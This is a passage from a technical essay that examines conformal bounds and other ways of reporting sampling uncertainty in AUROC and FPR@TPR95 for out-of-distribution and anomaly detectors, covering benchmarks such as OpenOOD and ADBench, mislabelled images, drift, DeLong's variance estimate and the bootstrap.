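The correction can change how two detectors rank by AUROC because detectors with the same AUROC can have different underlying FPRs. The margin rises steeply at low FPRs and then levels off, so a detector whose OOD images are spread between very low and very high FPRs loses less AUROC than one whose OOD images all sit near the average. The correction cannot change the ranking by FPR@TPR95 on a single OOD dataset, because it applies the same increasing function to each detector's FPR.

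Novello and colleagues draw two conclusions from these results. They consider the corrections significant because new methods often claim the state of the art by a fraction of a point. They also consider them mild enough for practical use, since one or two points of AUROC buy 99% confidence in the FPRs behind it. (They describe this as confidence that the FPR is "not overestimated", but an upper bound protects against underestimating it.)

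The second conclusion is well supported, but the first needs a qualification. A one-point correction matters a great deal for the claim that a detector's AUROC is at least 90%, but much less for the claim that one detector beats another by half a point, because it lowers both scores by about the same amount. The corrected table would show the same leader with nearly the same lead, even if that lead was due to luck. Determining whether it was due to luck requires the sampling error of the difference between the two scores.

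The corrections are also small compared with the variation between training runs. The energy score's FPR@TPR95 is 67.54% here, but its three-run average in the *RankOOD* table was 61.34%. The similar nearest-neighbour results in the two tables (34.54% and 34.01%) suggest that both use the same convention. If so, the classifier's random initialization could easily matter more than the 2.2-point correction.

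### Where the 2.2 points come from

Novello and colleagues do not explain the size of their corrections, but the formulas for the bounds reproduce most of them. The calculations in this subsection are not in their paper. In both of the CIFAR benchmarks of Zhang and colleagues, n is 9,000. With δ = 1%, the constant c in the asymptotic bound is then 4.21, and the margin at an FPR of p is 4.21 × √(p(1 − p)/9,000). The table compares this margin with the reported corrections to FPR@TPR95:

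| Detector and group | FPR@TPR95 | Reported correction | Asymptotic formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours, CIFAR-10 far | 23.88% | 1.89 points | 1.89 points |
| Nearest neighbours, CIFAR-10 near | 34.54% | 2.11 points | 2.11 points |
| Maximum softmax, CIFAR-10 near | 53.57% | 2.23 points | 2.21 points |
| Energy, CIFAR-10 near | 67.54% | 2.23 points | 2.08 points |
| ASH, CIFAR-10 near | 89.03% | 2.23 points | 1.39 points |

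Up to an FPR of one half, the formula matches the reported correction almost exactly. Above that, the formula's margin shrinks while the reported correction stays at about 2.2 points, because Bates and colleagues extend the Monte Carlo bound as a straight line from that point. The asymptotic margin peaks at one half, so the bound has a slope of 1 there, and extending it at that slope keeps the margin constant.

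The match also shows that the simulation step hardly changed the curve. The reported values fit a δ̂ (the adjustable failure probability in the asymptotic part) close to 1%, which is the value of δ.

Other bounds would have given smaller corrections in this range. At an FPR of one half, with the same n and δ, the margins are:

| Bound | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| Pointwise, valid only at a threshold chosen in advance | 1.2 points |
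| DKWM, valid at every threshold | 1.7 points |
| Monte Carlo, as reported | 2.2 points |

In their appendix, Novello and colleagues decide against DKWM because it "tends to provide much larger bounds than Simes". That is true at very low FPRs. For a detector with no false alarms on 9,000 images, the DKWM bound is 1.7% and the Simes bound is 0.1%. But DKWM is tighter than Simes above an FPR of about 4%, and tighter than the asymptotic bound above about 18%. Every group average of FPR@TPR95 in their CIFAR tables is above 23%, so DKWM would have made all of those corrections smaller, except where the average is so close to 100% that the cap on the bound matters.

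The choice of the Monte Carlo bound looks better for AUROC, because it lowers the scores of the detectors people would want to use by less than DKWM would. DKWM would lower the AUROC of almost every detector by about 1.7 points, however good the detector is. The Monte Carlo bound lowers it by 1.0 point for nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10's near group and by about 2.0 points for a detector that scores at random.

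For FPR@TPR95, even DKWM does more than necessary. A pointwise bound is enough there, as explained earlier, and it would almost halve the correction.

The ImageNet-200 results fit this account at δ = 5% but not at δ = 1%. For OpenMax on the far group, where the FPR@TPR95 is 32.29%, the reported correction at δ = 5% is 1.69 points, exactly what the formula gives for 9,000 images. At δ = 1%, the reported correction is 3.06 points, but the formula gives 2.07. On the near group, where the FPR is 63.32%, the reported correction is only 2.43 points.

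A more cautious δ̂ can't explain this, because it would scale the whole margin curve by the same factor and leave the margin smaller at 32% than at 63%. Novello and colleagues don't comment on the difference, and its cause is unclear. The difference also casts some doubt on the swaps in the ranking. Both swaps on ImageNet-200 occur at δ = 1% and disappear at δ = 5%.

### Results on ADBench

Novello and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADBench with 13 unsupervised detectors and δ = 5%. Their tables have 56 rows, some of which are separate classes from the same dataset. The corrections are much larger than on OpenOOD. One detector, isolation forest, splits the data at random and treats examples that are quickly separated from the rest as anomalous. Its AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.65 on glass, a forensic dataset of 214 examples, and from 0.70 to 0.54 on hepatitis, which has 80 examples.

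Detectors with close scores change rank more often here. On the glass dataset, isolation forest scores 0.77 before the correction and DAGMM, a detector based on a neural network, scores 0.76. After the correction, isolation forest scores 0.65 and DAGMM scores 0.66.

Novello and colleagues attribute the larger corrections to the test sets, which vary in size and are generally much smaller than OpenOOD's. They conclude that rankings on anomaly-detection benchmarks are brittle and that no method is provably better than the others. When they average over the datasets, however, the correction is similar for all 13 detectors.

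The explanation can be checked because h depends only on δ and the number of normal test rows. Han and colleagues resample datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows up to 1,000, cut those with more than 10,000 to 10,000, and test on 30% of the resulting rows. The table is based on the assumption that Novello and colleagues did the same. Its fourth column gives the largest margin that the asymptotic formula allows at any FPR. No AUROC correction should exceed this margin.

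| Dataset | Normal test rows | Test anomalies | Largest margin | Reported AUROC corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pima | 195 | 105 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| glass | 287 | 13 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| musk | 890 | 29 | 0.06 | 0.11 to 0.78 |
| speech | 1,088 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| magic.gamma | 1,945 | 1,055 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| cover | 2,971 | 29 | 0.03 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| fraud | 2,995 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.28 |

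The corrections for Pima and magic.gamma are as expected. The correction for Glass slightly exceeds the limit, but its test rows may include many copies of the same few originals, which would break the independence assumption behind the bound. The reported corrections for musk, speech, cover and fraud are harder to defend, because all four exceed the largest margin. Speech has over five times as many normal test rows as Pima, but its corrections are about twice as large. If Novello and colleagues did not cut cover and fraud to 10,000 rows, the corrections for those two datasets should be even smaller.

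Musk has the strangest results. Four detectors have an AUROC of 1.00 on it but conformal AUROCs of 0.57, 0.22, 0.58 and 0.32. By the averaging formula, a detector with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00 has an average FPR of at most 0.5% at the anomalies' scores, so with 890 normal rows it should have a conformal AUROC of about 0.98. ECOD has an AUROC of 0.95 and a conformal AUROC of 0.85, so the correction ranks it above the four detectors that separate the classes almost perfectly.

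The excess is largest where anomalies are few, although h shouldn't depend on the anomalies at all. This may be because the calculation used the number of corners of the ROC curve instead of the number of normal rows. Software often stores only the corners. The curve has at most about two corners per anomaly, so it has few corners when anomalies are few, and fewer still when the detector is nearly perfect.

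This guess fits several reported results well. For a detector that scores at random on speech, the curve would have about 36 corners, and using n = 36 gives a correction of 0.20, close to the reported 0.19. For the tables made from CIFAR-10 classes, with about 1,500 normal test rows and 79 anomalies, the guess gives 0.11, the typical reported value, while the true number of normal rows would give 0.04. But the guess fails on some of the smallest datasets, such as lymphography, where several detectors' AUROC falls only from 1.00 to 0.95. Novello and colleagues don't describe the calculation in enough detail to confirm the guess or rule it out.

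The sizes of the ADBench corrections are therefore unreliable evidence of how much a small ID sample matters. There is better evidence for the conclusion that rankings are brittle. Han and colleagues compared the unsupervised detectors with a statistical test across all 57 datasets and found none significantly better than the rest. The large standard errors calculated earlier for tables with few anomalies also support this conclusion.

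### The case for certification

Novello and colleagues have in mind OOD detectors that must pass certification. An example shows how much protection the conformal FPR would give a certifier, and what the trade-off would be.

Suppose a certifier requires an FPR of at most 36% at a fixed threshold and tests each detector on 9,000 ID images. A detector with a true FPR of 36.5% should fail, but if the certifier uses the empirical FPR, it passes 16% of the time by chance. If the certifier uses the conformal FPR with δ = 1%, the detector passes only if its empirical FPR is 33.9% or lower, which has a probability of less than one in a million.

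The protection also makes adequate detectors fail more often. A detector with a true FPR of 35% meets the requirement and would pass 98% of the time on its empirical FPR, but only about 1% of the time on its conformal FPR. A pointwise bound with the same δ would be less severe because the certifier has fixed the threshold in advance. It would pass this detector about 37% of the time and the inadequate one about 0.04% of the time.

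Novello and colleagues warn that a conformal metric is not necessarily a better estimate of the true value, and the reason is visible in the same numbers. At an FPR near 35%, the conformal value is 4.2 standard errors above the empirical one. It is closer to the true FPR only if the empirical value is too low by more than half that distance, which happens for about 2% of test sets. The empirical value is therefore the better choice as a single estimate of a detector's FPR, unless the purpose is to guarantee a limit, which requires the bound.

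## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

A conformal AUROC of 89.69% with δ = 1% does not mean that the detector's true AUROC is at least 89.69% with 99% confidence. The guarantee is narrower, and it rests on four premises:

1. The ID test images are independent draws from the distribution that the detector will meet in use.
2. Nobody chose or tuned the detector with the help of these images.
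3. The corrected FPR is at or above the true FPR at every threshold at once, except with probability δ.
4. The OOD test images are a fixed list, not a random sample.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the conformal AUROC is no higher than the AUROC between the whole ID population and these particular m OOD images.

This follows from the earlier formula, which gives the conformal AUROC as 1 minus an average of corrected FPRs. The bound holds at every threshold, so it doesn't matter where the OOD images' scores fall. The conclusion would hold even if the curators had picked the images after looking at the ID scores.

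The simultaneous bound is proven to hold if the draws are independent and the detector is fixed in advance, apart from a small simulation error in the Monte Carlo version. The other premises concern how people built the benchmark and how they will use the detector, and each could be false.

### The sampling error of the OOD images

Novello and colleagues hold the OOD images fixed throughout. In their illustration with house numbers as ID data, all three ROC curves, including the one that represents the true ROC, use the same CIFAR-10 images as OOD data, so the illustration can't show any error from the choice of OOD images. But OOD images are a sample too, and when the ID and OOD test sets are the same size, the OOD images often contribute at least as much error to the AUROC as the ID images do.

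The correction can be completed with Hoeffding's inequality. (This derivation is not in their paper or in the other sources cited here.) Suppose the m OOD images are independent draws from one OOD distribution, and that nobody used them to choose the detector. For each image, let V be the share of the ID population that it outscores:

```
V(j) = 1 − true FPR at the score of OOD image j,   for j = 1, …, m

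average of the V(j)     = AUROC between the ID population and these m images
expected value of V(j)  = true AUROC

P( average of the V(j) > true AUROC + t )  ≤  exp(−2mt²)
```

The V(j) are independent numbers between 0 and 1, which is all that Hoeffding's inequality needs. Setting the right-hand side to a second failure probability δ′ and solving for t gives the margin:

```
true AUROC  ≥  conformal AUROC − √( ln(1/δ′) / (2m) )
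with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′
```

The two failure probabilities add up because the limit can fail only if the ID bound fails or the OOD images happen to be unusually easy. With δ′ = 1%, the margin is 1.6 points for 9,000 OOD images and 5.9 points for 655. A conformal AUROC of 89.7% would become a lower limit of 88.1% with the larger OOD set and 83.8% with the smaller one. In both cases the OOD margin is larger than the roughly one point that the conformal correction took off for good detectors on CIFAR-10.

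Hoeffding's inequality is crude here, as it was for the FPR. Numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.9 can't vary as much as numbers that average 0.5, and a sharper form of the inequality uses this. For a conformal AUROC of 0.9, the limit is then the value A below 0.9 that solves 0.9 × ln(0.9/A) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − A)) = ln(1/δ′)/m. With δ′ = 1%, the margins are:

| OOD images | Simple margin (points) | Sharper margin (points) |
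| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 9,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 655 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 13 | 42 | 39 |

The last row corresponds to the glass dataset in ADBench, where 13 test anomalies are too few to guarantee much about any detector.

The same inequality covers OpenOOD's averages over several OOD datasets if each image is weighted by its share in the average. For G datasets with m₁, …, m_G images, m becomes G² divided by the sum of the 1/mᵢ. The near-OOD group for ImageNet has 49,000 images in SSB-hard and 5,879 in NINCO, so its average is as uncertain as one from a single dataset of about 21,000 images. NINCO contributes most of the uncertainty because it has half the weight but far fewer images.

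More OOD images from the same source would shrink this error, and more ID images would not.

### The threshold behind FPR@TPR95

For FPR@TPR95, the conformal value is a valid upper limit on the true FPR at the threshold the benchmark used. But the benchmark estimated that threshold from the m OOD scores, so the true TPR there is below 95% about half the time. The guarantee therefore covers the false-alarm rate at that threshold, but not the claim that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

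Statisticians have found the same problem in medical tests and spam filters. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) consider classifiers where one kind of error, such as declaring a cancer patient healthy, matters more than the other. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and, for each dataset, chose a threshold that kept the empirical rate of the serious error at or below 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

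Their repair is to pick a more cautious threshold from the ranked scores. Here the serious error is missing an OOD input. If the threshold is the k-th lowest OOD score, the true miss rate behaves like the k-th smallest of m uniform random numbers, so the binomial distribution again gives the chance that it exceeds 5%:

```
P( true TPR < 95% )  =  P( Binomial(m, 0.05) ≤ k − 1 )
```

The user takes the largest k for which this probability is at most δ′. Reehorst and Schniter use the same calculation on ID scores to limit false alarms. The table below shows the effect of the repair with δ′ = 1%. Its last column uses the earlier example of normal scores with an AUROC of 0.9, where the FPR at a true TPR of 95% is 43.3%.

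| OOD images | Empirical TPR to aim for | FPR at that TPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 655 | 97.1% | 53.3% |
| 1,000 | 96.6% | 50.5% |
| 9,000 | 95.5% | 45.5% |

With the FPR correction applied at the new threshold, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ − δ′ that the detector both catches at least 95% of OOD inputs and has a false alarm rate no higher than the stated value. This value is also an upper limit on the true FPR@TPR95, because a threshold that catches more than 95% of OOD inputs can't produce fewer false alarms than one that catches exactly 95%.

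With 1,000 OOD images, the correction adds about seven points to the FPR in this example, several times the 2.2 points that Novello and colleagues typically add for the ID side.

The correction can't work with very small OOD sets. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the most extreme score is not a cautious enough threshold, no other score can be. For a TPR of 95% and δ′ = 1%, even the lowest OOD score is not cautious enough when there are fewer than 90 OOD images. Of the ADBench examples above, Pima has enough anomalies (105), but musk, speech, cover, glass and fraud do not.

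### When ID is the positive class

Many papers, including the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), count ID inputs as positive. In these papers, "FPR at 95% TPR" is an average over the OOD images, so its bound has to use m instead of n.

Rozumnyi and colleagues report a rate of 65.0% for EVA02-L on Fi-ImageNet-1k, which is 426 accepted images out of 655. The pointwise (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit for that count is 69.3%, or 4.3 points higher, and allowing for this detector being the best of 21 raises the limit to about 71%. Using the 48,365 ID images as the sample size in the DKWM formula with δ = 1% would add only 0.7 points, but the rate was not measured on those images.

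A pointwise limit is enough here because the ID images set the threshold and are independent of the OOD images. The threshold needs a separate correction, which is Reehorst and Schniter's rule for limiting false alarms. With 48,365 ID images and a failure probability of 1%, this rule only raises the share of ID images accepted from 95% to about 95.2%.

Some papers mix the conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD samples as the positive class but measures the FPR "when 95 % of the ID data is correctly classified". Taken literally, this gives every detector an FPR of 5%, because the other 5% of the ID data are the false positives. The reported numbers are presumably the share of OOD images accepted as ID. The right sample size for a correction depends on whether the FPR is computed over ID or OOD images.

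### Many detectors on one test set

The guarantee holds at the stated δ for one detector fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a whole benchmark table, where readers compare many detectors and look at the winner. Novello and colleagues correct 18 detectors on each ID test set with δ = 1%, so the chance that at least one of the 18 bounds fails could be as high as 18%. With δ = 5%, it could be as high as 90%. The real chance is lower, since the detectors share the same images and their bounds tend to fail together.

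Computing each bound with δ/K, where K is the number of detectors, is a simple way to account for the selection effect described earlier. The failure probabilities then add up to at most δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, including the bound for the detector that scores highest.

Dividing δ among more detectors widens the margin slowly, because δ enters the formulas only through a logarithm. With 9,000 ID images and an overall δ of 1%, the DKWM margin grows from 1.7 points for one detector to 2.1 for 18 and 3.3 for a million. The asymptotic margin at an FPR of one half, which the Monte Carlo bound roughly follows, grows from 2.2 points for one detector to 2.9 for 18.

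K is the number of detectors, not OOD datasets, because one bound on a detector's FPR covers every threshold and so every OOD image. The same method run on three trained classifiers counts as three detectors. On the OOD side, however, each combination of detector and OOD dataset needs its own share of δ′. For 21 detectors on one set of 655 OOD images, the simple Hoeffding margin grows from 5.9 to 7.6 points.

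K is hard to know because it should include every version that someone tried on the test images, published or not. With a continuous setting, such as a weight between two features, there is no finite K to divide by. OpenOOD's separate tuning images avoid both problems, and Zhang and colleagues also use them to decide which checkpoint of a training run to keep. But these images can't correct for the slower selection that happens when a whole field develops methods against the same public test sets for years.

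Dividing by K gives a safe lower limit for each detector, but it also leaves open whether the winner is really the best, because the limits for two close detectors will usually overlap.

### Which OOD dataset

All these corrections account for error from random sampling within a given OOD distribution. A curator chooses that distribution, and detectors can rank very differently on another one.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) documented this in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. They compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using the same network architecture and training procedure throughout, without tuning on OOD images. The Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance to the nearest class in the network's internal features, had a higher AUROC than maximum softmax on 14 pairs and than ODIN on 12. No method beat another on all 16. When they trained on a tenth of the ID data,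 Mahalanobis beat ODIN on just 3 pairs.

They also built two two-dimensional toy datasets to show that the reversals need not come from noise or poor implementation. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two ID classes. A classifier is very confident about such points, so maximum softmax gets an AUROC of 0%, while a simple distance score gets 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray ID points. Maximum softmax now gets 100%, and the distance score gets 32.5% because the stray points make the OOD points look in-distribution.

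Later benchmarks have found the same thing on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues report that there is "no single winner" among the 40 or so methods in OpenOOD. Three of their AUROC rows illustrate it:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 88.03 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

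Among detectors that work on an ordinarily trained classifier, nearest neighbours is the best on CIFAR-10's near group, where it beats ASH by 15 points. ASH is the best on both ImageNet-1K groups, and it beats nearest neighbours there by 7 points. Sampling error at these test sizes is well under a point.

The classifier and the ID data also change between these columns, so the differences can't all be attributed to the OOD data. Rozumnyi and colleagues hold both fixed, running 21 detectors on EVA02-L with ImageNet as the ID data and 14 existing OOD datasets. Seven of the detectors have the lowest FPR on at least one dataset. The lowest achievable rate of accepted OOD images ranges from 1.2% on plant photographs to 48.2% on the hardest set. Some detectors may have come first by narrow margins, but sampling error does not explain a 47-point spread between datasets.

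Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent evaluation of existing methods. Better evaluation would help, but results on the toy datasets suggest that it can't produce a universal winner. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports this, since it implies that the ideal score depends on the OOD distribution.

Adding images to an existing OOD dataset makes its AUROC more precise but no more relevant to other kinds of input. Adding datasets would help more, but a statistical guarantee would require drawing them at random from the kinds of OOD data the detector will receive. Even then, the sample size would be the number of datasets. With the six OOD datasets OpenOOD uses for CIFAR-10, the simple Hoeffding margin for the average over all such datasets would be 62 points at δ′ = 1%.

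Some detectors are trained on OOD images. Zhang and colleagues note that in the first version of OpenOOD, these training images included classes that also appeared in the OOD test set, so a detector could learn the test classes directly. A conformal AUROC for such a detector would be formally valid, since the ID test images were untouched, but it would describe performance on kinds of OOD input that the detector had already seen.

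### Mislabelled images

The definitions assume that every image in the ID test set is in-distribution and that no image in the OOD set is, but neither assumption is quite true for ImageNet.

An earlier project, ReImageNet, had people relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and they could not assign 2,597 to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed these 2,597. Two annotators judged each image independently, using a description from a language model, a reverse image search and pictures of the most similar ImageNet classes. A third joined them when they disagreed. They found that 655 images were OOD, 962 did show an ImageNet class, and 980 were too ambiguous to classify. At least 1.3% of the ImageNet validation set, a standard ID test set, is therefore OOD.

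Intruders usually make the measured FPR slightly too high, because each one the detector correctly flags counts as a false positive. Suppose a detector flags 5% of genuine ID images and 35% of the 655 intruders, as the best detector on EVA02-L does. Its measured FPR on the full 50,000 images would be about 5.4%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out when contamination is harmless in this sense. Their calibration set has n₀ ID inputs and n₁ OOD inputs that nobody has noticed. Let β be the expected share of these OOD inputs that score above the threshold for a target false alarm rate of α. Then:

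```
false alarm rate  ≤  α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (β − α)
```

If the hidden OOD inputs exceed the threshold more often than the target rate, β is larger than α and the false alarm rate stays below the target. They tested this with CIFAR-10 as ID data, six sources of OOD images and a nearest-neighbour detector. With a target of 1%, the average results were:

| Calibration set | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
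| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left as it is | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Highest scores removed | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| OOD images removed after checking 50 labels | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The first row is safe, but with 5% contamination the detector catches only a little over half as many OOD images as it would with a clean calibration set. In the second row, automatic cleaning removes the highest-scoring images in the same proportion as the contamination. This also removes genuine ID images that look strange, which raises the false alarm rate to between 1.7 and 3.6 times the target. In the third row, a person checks the 50 highest-scoring images and removes only those that are OOD, which brings the rate back to about 1%.

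Dropping ambiguous images creates a milder form of the same danger. Rozumnyi and colleagues exclude their 980 ambiguous images from the ID test set. In the worst case, where all of these are ID images that a detector would flag, a measured false alarm rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of 6.9%. The conformal bound does not protect against this kind of underestimate.

Contamination of the ID test set also makes the false alarm rate look lower than it is if the detector gives the hidden OOD images unusually low scores. RankFeat, one of the detectors in OpenOOD, has an AUROC of 38% on ImageNet-200's far group, so it tends to score those OOD images below the ID ones.

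The opposite error, an ID image in the OOD set, is also common. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite the team behind NINCO, who found ID images in every popular OOD set for ImageNet that they inspected. If a share ε of the OOD set consists of typical ID images, each of these scores higher than half of the ID population on average, so the measured AUROC is (1 − ε) times the true one plus ε/2. With a true AUROC of 90% and ε = 5%, the measured AUROC would be 88%.

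Mislabeled ID images can also make the threshold for FPR@TPR95 too cautious. If 3 of 100 images labeled OOD are actually ID images with the lowest scores, a threshold that misses the lowest 5 misses only 2 of the 97 real OOD images, so the true TPR is nearly 98% and the FPR is higher than necessary. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) addresses this problem for Tong and colleagues' rule by adjusting the rank of the threshold, which makes it less conservative while still controlling the error with high probability.

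Collecting more images with the same labelling process would not remove any of these biases, but checking labels does. The experiment with 50 labels suggests that checking a small number of well-chosen labels can be enough.

### Drift after calibration

The inputs a detector receives after testing may differ from the test set while still being in-distribution, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. Zhang and colleagues include such cases in what they call full-spectrum detection. They add corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet images to the in-distribution test set and report that this poses a significant challenge for all current methods.

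Suppose a detector has an FPR of 10% on images like those in the test set, but 5% of future ID images come from new conditions, such as fog, in which it flags every image. Its FPR in use is then 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%. A conformal bound computed from clear-weather images would not account for this increase, and adding more clear-weather images would only bring the bound closer to 10%.

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured the effect of calibrating a detector on the wrong ID data across 96 combinations of network and datasets, including images, text and documents. The detectors used a nearest-neighbour score and a target FPR of 10%. Thresholds set on ID training data gave an actual FPR of 19.4% on ID test data, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on separate ID test data.

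The difference that Balachandran calls drift probably comes at least as much from using the same data twice as from a change in the world. The detector rescales the network's features using statistics from the same training data that later set the threshold, and some of the networks were also trained on those data. Training inputs then look more typical than new ones, so the threshold ends up too low. This explanation fits Balachandran's findings that the features differ in their spread and that correcting for a shift in their average does not reduce the difference. Neither data reuse nor drift would show up in the formula for the bound.

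Balachandran's method corrects for drift by setting the threshold on the incoming data, which is plentiful but unlabelled. It allows for the share of that data that might be OOD. In the 1,695 tests where the old threshold was clearly off, the new one kept the FPR below 10% every time, at 4.2% on average. However, it typically caught only about two thirds of the OOD inputs that a threshold based on labelled test data would have caught.

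Balachandran proves with two scenarios that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. In both, a user has set a threshold that 10% of ID inputs exceed, then notices that 14.5% of the stream exceeds it. In the first, the ID inputs have drifted, as in the fog example. In the second, the ID inputs are unchanged, but 5% of the stream is now OOD, with scores distributed like those of the highest-scoring ID inputs. The unlabelled scores are the same in both cases, so the user cannot tell from them which has happened.

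To keep the FPR at 10% in case the extra inputs above the old threshold come from drift, the user can flag only 10 of every 14.5 inputs above that threshold. If the extra inputs are OOD, the detector catches at most 69% of them, although the old threshold would have caught them all. A longer stream doesn't help, because the two scenarios produce the same scores. Labeling a random sample of recent inputs would distinguish the scenarios, and the ID inputs in that sample could serve as a new calibration set.

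## Other ways to report uncertainty in AUROC and false positive rates

Several alternatives to the conformal correction also address sampling error, though no statistical correction can fix drift or wrong labels. They differ in which samples' randomness they account for, whether they hold for a finite test set or only approximately, whether they bound the value on one side or both, and how wide their intervals are. The conformal AUROC accounts for the randomness of the ID images, holds for a finite test set and gives only a lower limit. Most of the alternatives also account for the randomness of the OOD images.

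### DeLong's variance estimate

In 1988 DeLong and colleagues published what is now the usual way to estimate the variance of an AUROC. The Hanley–McNeil approximation assumes a shape for the score distributions, whereas DeLong's method uses only the scores in the test set:

1. For each OOD image, compute the share of ID images that it outscores.
2. For each ID image, compute the share of OOD images that outscore it.
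3. Take the sample variance of each list, divide it by the length of the list, and add the two results.

In the nine-score example, the four OOD images score higher than 60%, 80%, 80% and 100% of the ID images. The five ID images score lower than 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% and 25% of the OOD images. The average of each list is the AUROC, which is 80% here.

```
OOD list:  variance 0.0267, divided by 4  =  0.0067
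ID list:   variance 0.1063, divided by 5  =  0.0213
sum                                       =  0.0279
standard error                            =  0.167
```

The ID images contribute most of the error, mainly because of the hard image at 0.55. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 0.47 to 1.13, which extends above the maximum possible value of 1.

The logit transformation fixes this by replacing the AUROC A with ln(A/(1 − A)), which can take any value, and dividing the standard error by A(1 − A) to match. The interval on the new scale is 1.39 ± 2.05, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.97.

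The method relies on a normal approximation, so its coverage (the share of test sets whose interval contains the true value) could be below 95% for small samples. Shu and Zou checked this with 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. Coverage was close to 95% in every setting, including one with 63 observations. Their scores were normally distributed, their true AUROCs were between 0.7 and 0.9, and neither group was more than twice the size of the other. The simulations did not test cases such as a table with 285 normal rows and 15 anomalies, or a detector with an AUROC of 0.99.

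### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the variance formula with simulation. The stratified version draws n scores with replacement from the ID scores and m from the OOD scores, and recomputes the AUROC. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use 10,000 resamples to compute an interval for the AUROC of a detector built on a generative image model. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC is 0.946, with an interval of 0.943 to 0.949. The interval is narrow because the test sets are large, with 10,000 and 26,032 images respectively. It accounts for sampling error in both test sets, but only for one trained model, so it does not include variation between training runs.

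An advantage of the bootstrap is that it works for metrics without a convenient variance formula. For FPR@TPR95, each resample gets its own threshold, so the interval includes the threshold noise that the conformal FPR leaves out. In the normal example with 1,000 images on each side, the combined standard error was 3.1 points, so a one-sided 95% limit is about 5 points above the reported FPR. The conformal margin with δ = 5% is also about 5 points, but it covers only the ID images. (In exchange, it holds at every threshold.)

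The bootstrap fails when the test set contains too few errors to resample. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured the coverage of 95% intervals for simple proportions. The results apply directly to an FPR at a fixed threshold. For a true rate of 95%, or equally 5%, the bootstrap and the Wald interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) covered the true value only 66% of the time with 20 observations and about 40% of the time with 10.

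These numbers arise because a detector with a true FPR of 5% has a 36% chance of raising no false alarms on 20 images. When that happens, every bootstrap resample also has no false alarms, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Anglin found that when the bootstrap interval missed the true value, it usually made the classifier look too good.

Anglin recommends intervals that allow for errors the sample happened not to contain:

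- The Wilson interval pulls the estimate towards one half, much as four extra observations would.
- The Agresti–Coull interval literally adds two successes and two failures before applying the Wald formula.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval is the two-sided version of the bound used earlier. Its coverage is never below 95%, but it is slightly wider.
- For the bootstrap, Anglin adds one success and one failure to the data before resampling. This brought coverage to about 95% or higher even with 10 observations.

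If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 images, the upper limit on its false positive rate is 0% with the Wald interval, 7.1% with the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and 8.7% with the Agresti–Coull interval.

AUROC has the same problem. If 15 anomalies all outscore 285 normal rows, every resample has an AUROC of 1, so the bootstrap interval is 1 to 1. DeLong's variance estimate is also zero, and the logit of 1 is infinite.

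### Finite-sample limits for both samples

Limits with a guarantee for finite samples avoid this problem. Xu and Tan (2026) construct two in *Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data*. Their data are counts in score ranges, such as patients per age group, but both constructions also work for individual scores.

One of them places a DKW band around each score distribution. With a total failure probability of δ split between the two bands, the half-widths are:

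```
ε(ID)  = √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) )
ε(OOD) = √( ln(4/δ) / (2m) )

AUROC − ε(ID) − ε(OOD)  ≤  true AUROC  ≤  AUROC + ε(ID) + ε(OOD)
```

The lower limit uses the highest ID scores and the lowest OOD scores that their bands allow. The upper limit uses the reverse. On a ROC plot, the lower limit shifts the curve right by ε(ID) and down by ε(OOD).

With 1,000 images on each side and δ = 5%, each half-width is 4.7 points. An AUROC of 0.90 then has limits of 0.806 and 0.994. Keeping the moved curves inside the unit square narrows the range to 0.809–0.954 if the scores are normal with equal spread.

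The other construction is tighter for AUROC alone. Pair the ID and OOD images at random, using each image at most once. This gives k independent pairs, where k is the smaller of n and m. The AUROC is the average result over all such pairings, and averaging can't make the tail bound for a single pairing worse. The sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality from the previous section therefore applies with k observations:

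```
lower limit = the value L below A that solves
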